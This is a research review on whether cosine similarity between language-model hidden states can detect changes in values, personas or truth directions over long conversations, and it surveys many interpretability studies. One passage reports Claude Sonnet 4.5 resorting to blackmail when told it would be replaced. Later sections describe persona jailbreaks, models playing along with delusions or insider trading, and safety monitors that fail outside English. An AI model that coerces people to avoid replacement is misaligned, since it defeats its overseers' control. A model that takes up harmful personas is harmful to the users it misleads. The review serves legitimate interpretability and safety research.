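Format can affect a measurement even when researchers are studying something else. *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) tested whether an agent called Ada lost its specified identity as its context filled up. The measure combined the differences between Ada's answers to a few test questions into one number, and did not use hidden states. This number fell significantly as the context grew, which looked like identity drift, but the filler was a single bureaucratic passage repeated many times. When Tanner replaced it with varied text, there was no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens. The original drop therefore reflected the repetition,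 which could be detected only by changing the filler.

A similarity score needs a baseline on the same topic, because these scores tend to follow topic much more closely than opinion. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well embedding models built for search could find arguments on a requested side of a claim, either supporting or attacking it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models tested, 39.7 percent of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. If both sides were equally common, a model that ignored the requested side would pick the wrong one about half the time.

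They also removed single words from the search query and measured how the cosine changed. Words in the claim accounted for about three quarters of the total change. Removing a word such as "supporting" or "attacking" changed the similarity to arguments on the wrong side by only 0.036 on average. After training on pairs that differed in stance, the model chose the wrong side 2 percent of the time, but on another dataset it retrieved more than twice as many off-topic arguments that took the requested side. These are specialised search models, and a chat model's hidden states may behave differently. Still, two texts that express opposite values about the same subject could easily score higher than two that express the same value about different subjects.

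The most demanding text comparison is with a text that uses the same words to express the opposite value. "Put accuracy before comfort" and "Put comfort before accuracy" contain the same words, so a difference between their hidden states must come from how the words relate to each other. The matched texts that Jin and colleagues wrote for security come close to this standard.

The equivalent for YAR would be a version that reverses the five drives and changes nothing else. Suppose the reversed version had a similarity of 0.995 to the original, while faithful paraphrases had 0.989. The score would track wording more than priorities, and a cluster of paraphrases would be no evidence of a shared value. If reversed versions consistently scored lower than paraphrases with equally large changes in wording, the hidden states would at least distinguish the priorities. This test would have been quick,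 since the main run on Llama took about 87 seconds.

Paraphrases of a rival value show how tightly any well-defined set of texts clusters. Sigma was the rival value for YAR, though a rival should be as long and detailed as the target. If paraphrases about security cluster just as tightly as paraphrases about honesty, the tight honesty cluster is not evidence that the model has a special commitment to honesty.

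Shuffling labels addresses chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 20 shuffles the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. If a researcher reports the best of several layers, each shuffle has to repeat the search across those layers, as in the calibration of CKA. But shuffling can't remove a confound. If all the honesty texts are about medicine and all the others are about sport, the real labels will score higher than nearly every shuffle because of the topic.

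The unit of shuffling or splitting also matters when neighbouring samples resemble each other. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined work that used language models' hidden states to predict brain responses to text. Some studies had put sentences from the same passage in both the training and the test data. With that split, a simple baseline that only represented nearby sentences as similar matched or outperformed GPT-2 XL. Holding out whole passages reduced the baseline's score to zero. In a study of conversations, the equivalent is to hold out whole conversations instead of individual turns.

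### Untrained models

If a copy of the model with random weights produces the same result, training isn't needed to explain it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found activity that appeared to predict social emotions.

The paper repeats this kind of check on language models. In one experiment, the researchers averaged BERT's hidden states over each film review and trained a probe at every layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. They then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better.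 A random network can score well because some of the information in the input words survives random layers. *No Training Required* (2019) had already found that untrained sentence encoders gave surprisingly good results when they started from trained word vectors.

This matters for the YAR experiment, which used the same kind of average. Paraphrases tend to repeat names, commands and technical terms, so they might cluster in an untrained copy of Llama too. The evidence of learning would be the trained model's additional separation over the untrained copy, not the full gap between 0.989 and 0.974.

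Recent work on sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks hidden states down into a few active features from a large dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary and randomised Pythia models. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features looked about equally interpretable. But features from the random models tended to respond to single tokens, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

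Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When single features had to identify a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. A direction that researchers can name and use for classification is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

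A random control separates what the model learned from what was already in the input, and sometimes much of a result remains after the comparison. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders from a trained Pythia-1B did significantly better than those from a random one on most tests that used labelled concepts. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the final layers of a small Pythia model encoded the locations of places clearly better than random layers on top of the same word embeddings.

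"Untrained" can refer to several controls, and the choice affects the result. Heap and colleagues used the model's weights from before training, new random weights throughout, and new random weights with the trained word embeddings kept. They matched the new weights to the average and spread of the trained ones, because the size of the weights affects the hidden states. Keeping the embeddings tests what the later layers add, while replacing them also removes what the model learned about individual words. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, a model whose weights all came from a normal distribution predicted almost nothing about brain responses, although earlier studies had found that untrained models did quite well.

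When an untrained model predicts brain responses well, the reason may be simple. Hadidi and colleagues found that sentence position and word rate accounted for over 98 percent of the variation in brain responses that an untrained GPT-2 XL could explain. Some researchers had taken the success of untrained models as a sign that the transformer architecture is inherently brain-like.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the hidden states among its suggested comparisons. This control works for other methods but is useless for cosine similarity and CKA, which do not change when all the states rotate together.

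When developers try to instil a value after a model has learned to predict text, the most useful baseline may be the same model before that later training. A network with random weights can't represent honesty as a topic, so scoring higher than one shows only that the model learned something. The earlier version has already learned a great deal about honesty from its training text. If its similarity scores are the same as the finished assistant's, the scores provide no evidence that the later training produced the value.

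## Can a value change while cosine similarity stays high?

A value can reverse completely while cosine similarity stays above 0.99, provided that the value makes up only a small part of the hidden state. Suppose a state has length 40, and one coordinate is +2 when the model puts honesty first and −2 when it puts the user's comfort first. If that coordinate flips and nothing else changes, the dot product of the two states is 1,596 − 4 = 1,592. Both states still have length 40, so

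cos = 1,592 / 1,600 = 0.995

More generally, if the value accounts for a fraction p of the state's squared length, reversing it gives a cosine of 1 − 2p. Here p is 0.25 percent. For a reversal to lower the cosine to 0.9, p would have to be 5 percent.

Words with clearly different meanings can score this high in practice. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) describes a system that adds memory to a language model without changing its weights. One of its classifiers could not distinguish "wife" from "brother", whose hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.99. "City" and "profession" scored 0.97. The differences lay in components too small to affect the cosine much, and a learned projection that isolated them fixed the problem.

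### Why a small component can decide the output

Later layers give some directions much more weight than others. Suppose the model is about to answer "yes" or "no", and the remaining layers make the score for "yes" exceed the score for "no" by 1.5 times the value coordinate. If the coordinate changes from +2 to −2, that difference changes from 3 to −3, and the probability of "yes" falls from 95 percent to 5 percent. Adding 20 along a new direction that the later layers ignore would lower the cosine to 0.89 but leave the answer unchanged.

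Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, give a formula for the effect of a small change δ in a hidden state on the probabilities of the next token:

change in output ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

The change in output is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much two probability distributions differ. J describes how a change at this layer alters the final hidden state, and H describes how a change in the final state alters the probabilities. The distance between two states would be a good guide to the difference in output if G weighted all directions equally, but in GPT-2 Small it weights them very unequally. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimension of only a few percent of the full space.

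In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small change to the hidden states had a large effect on the model's behavior. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, placed the model in a fictional company, where it learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model used blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Adding a direction for "desperate", at 5 percent of the average length of a hidden state, raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero.

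For a state of average length that is perpendicular to this direction, the two steered versions have a cosine similarity of 0.995, the same as in the first example. That figure applies only where the researchers intervened, and because they steered throughout the scenario, the difference could grow in later layers and accumulate over many tokens. Desperation is also not a value. In addition, the researchers used an early snapshot of the model because the final one too often identified the scenario as a test. Still, a component of this size was enough to change a decision with obvious moral content.

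Training can produce a model that relies on a feature even though that feature accounts for little of the variance in its hidden states. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one easy and one hard. It classified new inputs perfectly on both. In the hidden states just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent, although the network used each for the same kind of yes-or-no decision. The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

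Nobody knows whether a language model's priorities resemble the hard feature, but it seems plausible. A few words are often enough to identify a text's topic, but whether a reply puts honesty before comfort depends on what the speaker knows, what they say and what the listener would like to hear.

### Thirty personas in three models

The most detailed test of this problem in dialogue is *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, by Sun, Lu and colleagues. They wrote 30 personas that differed in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area, and assigned them through the system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B each played every persona in 20 conversations, four on each of five topics, with 15 replies per conversation. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token before each reply, then tried to identify the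 persona from it in four ways:

- A linear probe learns a weight for every coordinate and every persona from labelled examples.
- Cosine neighbours finds the ten labelled states with the highest cosine similarity to a new state and lets them vote on its persona, with closer ones counting more.
- The supervised subspace keeps only the ten directions that matter most to the linear probe, then runs the same vote.
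- The PCA subspace keeps the ten directions along which the states vary most, whatever the cause, and runs the same vote. PCA is short for principal component analysis.

They fitted everything on one set of conversations and tested it on others. The scores below are AUCs (the same measure as AUROC), where chance is 0.5. The scores are averaged over the personas and come from the deepest layer tested in each model.

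| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbours, full state | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine neighbours, supervised subspace | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine neighbours, PCA subspace | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

In Qwen and Mistral, cosine similarity on the full states did little better than guessing, although the probe recovered a fair amount of information about the persona from the same states. The researchers acknowledge that a probe trained on labels will usually beat a fixed similarity measure, so comparing the supervised and PCA subspaces is more informative. Both methods use cosine and keep ten directions out of 4,096. The supervised directions closed 59 to 69 percent of the gap to the probe, while the PCA directions did worse than the full state. Much of the information about the persona therefore lay outside the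 directions in which the states varied most.

The usual corrections for anisotropy did not help. Subtracting the mean state changed the cosine neighbours' AUC by less than 0.005, and removing up to 25 top components left it about the same or slightly lower. After these corrections, other differences between the states can still affect cosine similarity more than the persona does.

A low baseline similarity did not make cosine neighbours reliable either. Random pairs of states had an average cosine of 0.205 in Mistral, 0.346 in Llama and 0.618 in Qwen, yet cosine neighbours did much worse in Mistral than in Llama.

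### When the gap shrinks

The same methods gave a different result for the sentiment of single sentences. The comparison used the five emotions in the personas and 1,000 sentences from SST-5, a set of film-review sentences graded on a five-point sentiment scale. Projecting onto the supervised subspace raised the AUC for persona emotion by 0.095 in Llama, 0.130 in Qwen and 0.154 in Mistral, while the AUC for sentiment changed by −0.024, +0.013 and −0.063, in the same order.

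The probe still beat cosine neighbours on sentiment, but by only 0.029 to 0.091, compared with about 0.18 to 0.23 on personas. The number of categories can't explain the difference, because both tasks had five. Reducing the persona data to about 1,000 states shrank the gains but left them positive in all three models.

The two settings also differ in other ways, such as the system prompt and the conversation history, so the comparison doesn't identify a cause. One plausible explanation is that sentiment is much of what distinguishes one review sentence from another, whereas a persona is a small part of a conversation about something else. The same would usually be true of a model's values.

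### Fifteen turns later

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the persona information changed over the conversation. They fitted one supervised subspace to states from many turns and measured the share of the states' squared length inside it at each turn. The share varied by at most 0.7 percentage points in any model. In Llama, that was a relative decline of about 18 percent, which implies that the subspace held only about 4 percent of the squared length. Reversing a state's entire component in such a subspace would still leave a cosine of 0.92, by the formula at the start of this section.

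The share was stable, but in two of the three models the personas became harder to tell apart within the subspace. Between the first turn and the fifteenth, the AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral, while Qwen stayed at 0.643. Both drops exceeded the limit of 0.03 that the researchers had set in advance.

Even if a constant fraction of the hidden state lies in a "value subspace", the value may not be constant. The fraction measures only how much of the state lies in the subspace, so the state can change a lot within the subspace while the fraction stays the same. For example, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same length but could represent different personas.

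The advantage of the supervised subspace over PCA did not grow steadily as the conversations went on. The gain over the full state depended on the amount of data used. A new subspace fitted to the 600 states from the first turn alone gave a gain of 0.089 in Llama but a slightly negative one in Qwen and Mistral. At turn 15, the gain differed from these figures by only 0.008 in Qwen and 0.017 in Mistral, so projection hardly helped in those two models then either. With 30 personas, 600 states provide only 20 examples of each, which may be too few to find the right directions.

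The study has larger limits as evidence about values. The persona was in the system prompt at every turn, so the probe may only have detected the instructions. The study also didn't test behaviour, and it compared different personas without observing a change in one model's priorities. Its result therefore shows that cosine similarity can miss information in hidden states, but not how often it misses a real change of values.

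### What cosine discards about length

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so it also can't detect that a value coordinate has doubled if the rest of the state has doubled too. This may matter less than it seems, because most current transformers rescale the state before passing it to each attention or feed-forward block. But the state's length still affects how much a later update can change its direction.

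Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found what looks like a case where vector length is essential. They measured how much the hidden states moved from one token to the next while seven models solved problems, and tested whether this movement distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the five reasoning models, cosine similarity usually did much worse than Euclidean distance, so they concluded that the signal was mainly in the magnitude of the movement. In the other two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, cosine similarity often did better.

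The numbers don't support this conclusion very well. Cosine similarity falls as states move apart, while Euclidean distance rises, so the two should rank solutions in opposite orders. Reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.17 gives one with an AUROC of 0.83. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its last column reverses the cosine ranking.

| Model | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Cosine, reversed |
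|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

After the reversal, cosine is about as informative as Euclidean distance in every model, and the two exceptions disappear. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, Euclidean distance still scores modestly higher in the three Qwen3 models, at 0.67 to 0.72 compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for cosine. Length apparently adds some information, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

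The persona study also supports this, since replacing cosine with Euclidean distance changed the neighbours' AUC by no more than 0.02. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but for detecting a change of values this is probably a smaller problem than the large components unrelated to the value.

### Low similarity can mislead as well

Two hidden states can also look very different when nothing relevant has changed. This can happen because the topic is different or because of the scale at which the network stores a feature. Suppose a layer represents two texts as (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the second coordinate marks the value. Their cosine similarity is 0.8. If the layer stored the second coordinate at ten times the size and the next layer divided it by ten, the output would be identical, but the cosine would be −0.83. If the layer stored it at a tenth of the size and the next layer multiplied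 it by ten, the cosine would be 0.998.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove a general version of this for networks with two linear layers. Two such networks can have the same hidden representations but compute different functions, and they can also compute the same function with very different representations. However, networks that have to keep working when noise disturbs their weights must use representations that reflect the task. This may be one reason why similarity is often informative in practice, though it isn't guaranteed to be.

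*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) links hidden-state similarity to consistent behaviour. The researchers gave an AI agent the same questions several times and compared its hidden states across runs at the fourth step. The more similar the states were, the less the number of steps varied between runs (correlation −0.35). The quarter of questions with the most similar states had about a quarter as much variation as those with the least similar. But a steady number of steps is not a value, and similarity explains only about 12 percent of the variance.

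### When another measure is better

Several of the alternatives fit one formula for the distance between two states a and b:

d(a, b)² = (a − b)ᵀ M (a − b)

The matrix M sets how much each direction counts. If all directions count equally, d is the Euclidean distance. If M = vvᵀ, where v is a value direction of length 1, d is the difference between the two states' projections onto v. If M is the matrix G from earlier, d reflects how much the difference between the states would affect the next token.

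The two states in the opening example are 4 apart in Euclidean distance. By comparison, two random states of length 40 are about 46 apart if their cosine similarity is 0.346, the average in Llama. The example's states are also 4 apart when projected onto the value direction, but there typical differences in topic no longer hide the change.

Projection is the better choice when researchers know which value they are looking for and have labelled examples in which the value varies but the topic and wording do not. They also need enough examples to fit the directions and new conversations to test them on. One direction may not be enough, since the gains in the persona study levelled off at about 10 to 20 directions. The PCA results show that the largest directions of variation are not a substitute for labels.

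A metric based on the model's output needs no labels for the value. Cavanagh and colleagues took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by changing one token. For every pair of versions, they compared the distance between the prompts' input embeddings with the change in next-token probabilities. In Qwen3-0.6B, the rank correlation with that change was 0.21 for cosine distance and 0.84 for a distance that adds up the metric along a straight path between the two prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.91.

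This was a hard test for cosine because all the edits were small and almost equally far apart. The study also used two small models and compared input embeddings, not the hidden states of later layers. The path-based metric takes more compute than running the model on both prompts and comparing the outputs, so its main use is to explain which differences matter. It covers only the next token, but a change in priorities might not affect the reply until several sentences later.

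Raw cosine similarity can be adequate when texts differ mainly in the property of interest. This may be true of sentiment in single sentences from reviews, or of a value in carefully matched texts.

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a new metric alone can solve the problem. Weighting every direction equally, however little it varies, would add a lot of noise, because many components of a hidden state have no effect on behaviour. A metric learned from labels avoids this, but it covers only the properties that someone thought to label. For example, researchers who project onto an honesty direction may detect a change in honesty but miss a change in how much weight the model gives to security.

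## Does a value direction keep its meaning as the conversation changes?

A value direction doesn't reliably keep its meaning over a conversation. In one model, a fixed direction that scored true answers above false ones at the start of a conversation later scored false answers above true ones for questions on the conversation's topic. The clearest evidence concerns facts, and there is much less evidence about values.

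### Direction, position and meaning

Three things could be stable here, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others:

- The direction is the fitted vector. Researchers who fit it once and reuse it keep it the same by construction, so they have to fit it again on later states to learn whether the model's encoding has changed.
- The position is where a particular statement or reply falls along the direction.
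- The meaning is what a high position indicates, such as that a statement is true or that the model favours an option.

Suppose the second coordinate of a hidden state separates true answers from false ones. At the start of a conversation, the state for the true answer to some question is (20, 2) and the state for the false answer is (20, −2). Ten turns later, they are (20, −1) and (20, 1). The two states still differ along the direction (0, 1), but the true answer now has the negative value. The cosine between the two states for the true answer is 0.99, so raw similarity between turns would again fail to reveal the change.

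Whether the meaning has changed depends on what the direction originally represented. The numbers would be the same if it represented truth and has stopped working for this question, or if it represented what the current speaker holds to be true and still works, but the speaker has changed.

The direction in which a model encodes a concept can also change with context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares truth directions with and without added context, and reports that relevant context usually changed them more than random context did.

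### Fitting directions for factuality and ethics

Lampinen and colleagues tracked positions along fixed directions in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assembled a set of yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the true answer. Some were general questions about the model's identity or basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

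They added each question to the conversation once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then fitted a logistic regression on 90 percent of the general questions, with no earlier conversation in the prompt. The regression gives each answer a score φ, which is positive when it classifies the answer as true. They fitted an ethics direction in the same way, using yes/no questions about ethics.

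To summarise a set of questions, they added up the gaps between the two answers:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

If the correct answer to a question scores +3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the correct answer later scores −1 and the wrong one +2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin therefore means wrong answers score higher overall than correct ones along the direction.

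A shift that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin. If both scores fell by 4, to −1 and −6, the question would still add 5, even though the classifier would classify both answers as false. In one of the conversations, all the answers did move somewhat towards the "false" side.

### Opposite day

The first test was a short exchange in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two example questions with wrong answers. After the announcement, the direction was much worse at separating true from false answers to new science questions, and after the examples it ranked the false answers higher. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent. The ethics direction also reversed, and both reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B too.

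The "factuality" direction may have tracked the answer the model was trained to give rather than the true answer, which would explain this result. In ordinary chats, the two are nearly always the same, so a classifier can't distinguish them.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the factuality direction, adding opposite-day examples labelled by the real facts. The new direction had to score the true answer higher even when the conversation called for the false one. They used this direction in all later experiments on factuality.

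They report no such refit for ethics. The ethics reversal therefore shows only that a simple direction fails when a user asks for inverted answers. A model with stable priorities could produce the same result by answering as asked. The questions also test only whether a model can tell which answer is ethical, not how much weight it gives ethics.

### Longer conversations

The main experiments used two conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user discusses consciousness with another model. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither transcript, but its answers changed greatly on the topics they covered:

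| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The hidden states followed the same pattern. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative, even with the refitted direction.

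The general questions were stable partly because of how the researchers chose the layer. They chose it based on how well the direction worked on held-out general questions, and they included the target conversations in that check. However, the order of the results was the same in every layer they examined, so the choice of layer does not explain why the two sets of questions gave different results.

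A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect to the replayed one. In a transcript where two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. After the chakras conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the scores considerably closer to the correct answers, but the margin did not become positive again.

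Stories had much less effect when the conversation presented them as fiction. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its scores for related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. Reading about a claim was apparently not enough to reverse the scores.

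The 12B version of Gemma changed in a similar but weaker way, and the 4B version showed little reliable change. The 4B model may be worse at using a long context, so its steadiness is not evidence of more stable values.

Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with another direction, fitted to the state just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer yes. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer no to questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect with and without the conversation. Steering that works as intended in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

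The study covers only a few conversations. The researchers read the factuality direction after the answer, so they also could not test whether the model uses that direction to choose an answer.

### Role play, changed belief or the expected answer?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model was playing a role and represented as true whatever its character would believe. This fits the findings that the scores changed with every switch of sides in the debate and that stories had only a weak effect.

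A second possibility is that the conversation changed something more like a belief. It would depend on the transcript, but it should persist after the role ends, survive a challenge and affect the model's reasoning about other things. The partial recovery after one critical exchange is some evidence against this.

The third possibility is that even the refitted direction tracked the answer Gemma was likely to give. The results do not rule this out, because Gemma's replies changed along with its hidden states. The opposite-day examples train a classifier to ignore an explicit request for inverted answers, but a conversation can make a false answer likely in other ways.

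Further tests at the end of the chakras conversation could separate these explanations:

| Test | If the model is playing a role | If its belief has changed | If the direction tracks the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the character to lie | Scores follow the character's view | Scores follow the new belief | Scores follow the lie |
| End the role and ask again | Original scores return | Reversed scores remain | Scores follow whatever answer is now likely |
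| End the role and ask for advice that depends on the claim | Advice relies on the original facts | Advice relies on the new claim | No clear prediction |

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) fitted a truth probe to a model's first answers and then left the probe unchanged. When a user merely asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, the model almost never corrected a mistake, yet the probe's score for the repeated mistakes rose by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also rose when the model adopted a correct answer from the user. It therefore rose for the answer the model kept, whether or not that answer was true.

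After one additional turn in which a user argued for wrong answers, the same probe's AUROC for telling correct replies from incorrect ones fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Llama-3-8B showed a similar rise for repeated mistakes, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models. Tran's result is a reason to test each probe for this problem, but it doesn't show that all probes have it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the expected-answer explanation more directly. They gave models personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed a true and a false answer after the same persona prompt and checked which one a probe scored as more truthful. In Llama 3.3 70B, earlier probes had AUROCs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

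Many of these probes responded to whether an answer obeyed instructions. In one test, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction, and all but one of the earlier probes usually scored it above the true one. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions where the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, much like the opposite-day refit. The new probe reached 0.976 with the persona prompts in Llama and at least 0.90 in Gemma 3 27B, the model Lampinen and colleagues had studied.

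A direction can keep tracking the facts while a model plays a character who denies them, which makes the reversal in the chakras conversation harder to interpret. A long conversation may affect a model more deeply than a one-line persona prompt, or the refitted direction may still have mixed truth with something else. Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would help distinguish these explanations, but that probe might also have undiscovered weaknesses. Another probe passed all of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confounds in Gemma 4 but scored only 0.171 with the persona prompts.

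*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared role play with deeper changes. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and measured its truth scores for false claims those figures would have believed. The average false statement scores 0 on their scale, and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the scores for these claims by only 0.05, and prompting alone also changed them little.

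Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice makes a model behave badly much more widely, had a larger effect. This training raised the truth scores of claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the misaligned model stood by 56 percent of its false claims, compared with 14 percent for the model trained to play a character. It also reasoned consistently from its false claims 82 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the character-trained model. These changes came from training, but researchers could apply the same two behavioural tests at the end of a long conversation.

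The closest result for values comes from a 2026 experiment by Gilg and colleagues, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?*. On a direction for how much a model likes a task, creative writing scored high and writing a phishing email scored low. When the model took on an evil persona, phishing scored high. The direction apparently kept its meaning if it meant "what the current persona prefers". Someone who had labelled it "what the model values" would have to conclude that the model's values had reversed.

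### The Assistant Axis

If preferences depend on the persona, it would be useful to know which persona is active. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, constructed a direction for this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and oracle, and had the model answer 240 questions in each role.
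2. A second model judged whether each reply was fully in character. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the replies that passed, to get one vector per role.
3. They did the same for replies that the model gave as its ordinary self.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average for the ordinary replies. The result is the Assistant Axis.

The axis closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most. In all three models, the default assistant lies near one extreme of that direction. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lie towards the same end, and characters such as ghosts and bards lie towards the other. A similar structure exists in models that haven't yet been trained as assistants. When the researchers steered these models towards the assistant end, the text increasingly described helpful people such as therapists and consultants.

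In tests for persona drift, a gradual move away from the default persona, other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed in the assistant range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the nature of AI. In one conversation, Qwen at first hedged about its consciousness but ended up encouraging the user's delusions.

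The model's position depends largely on what the user has just asked, so "drift" may suggest more momentum than there is. A numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10 percent of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. In one case, a prompt led Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading, but ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the assistant range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

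The position on the axis also predicts harmful behaviour to some extent. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests, one per conversation. The position after the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining about 15 to 27 percent of the variance. When the first reply was near the assistant end, the model rarely gave a harmful reply to the request that followed.

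### What steering along the axis adds

Steering a model along the axis changes its replies. When Lu and colleagues pushed models away from the assistant end, the models more often adopted human or other identities, with invented names and careers. They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. These jailbreaks assigned the model a harmful persona, and without steering they succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time. The same harmful questions without a jailbreak got harmful replies at most 4.5 percent of the time. Steering towards the assistant end made the jailbreaks significantly less effective, and the models usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

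Constant steering can damage other abilities, so the researchers also tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ. With v as the axis scaled to length 1:

new state = h + v × max(τ − h · v, 0)

If the threshold is 10, capping adds 3 along the axis to a state whose projection is 7 and leaves a state at 12 unchanged. Capping states at several middle-to-late layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its summary.

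The threshold works less well when the language changes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) constructed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Two independent English versions had a cosine similarity of 0.969, but the other languages' similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili versions had a similarity of 0.886, so noise explains only a small part of the difference between Swahili and English.

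The model's default state was above the English threshold only in English. If a user switched to any of the other 30 languages, a monitor calibrated in English could report persona drift even though the model was behaving as it does by default. Part of this difference may reflect a real weakness, since safeguards are known to work less well in languages with little training data. Yoo and colleagues also found that steering away from the assistant end of a language's own axis produced harmful replies more often than doing the same with the English axis, by 2.1 percentage points on average.

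### Is closeness to the default persona evidence of values?

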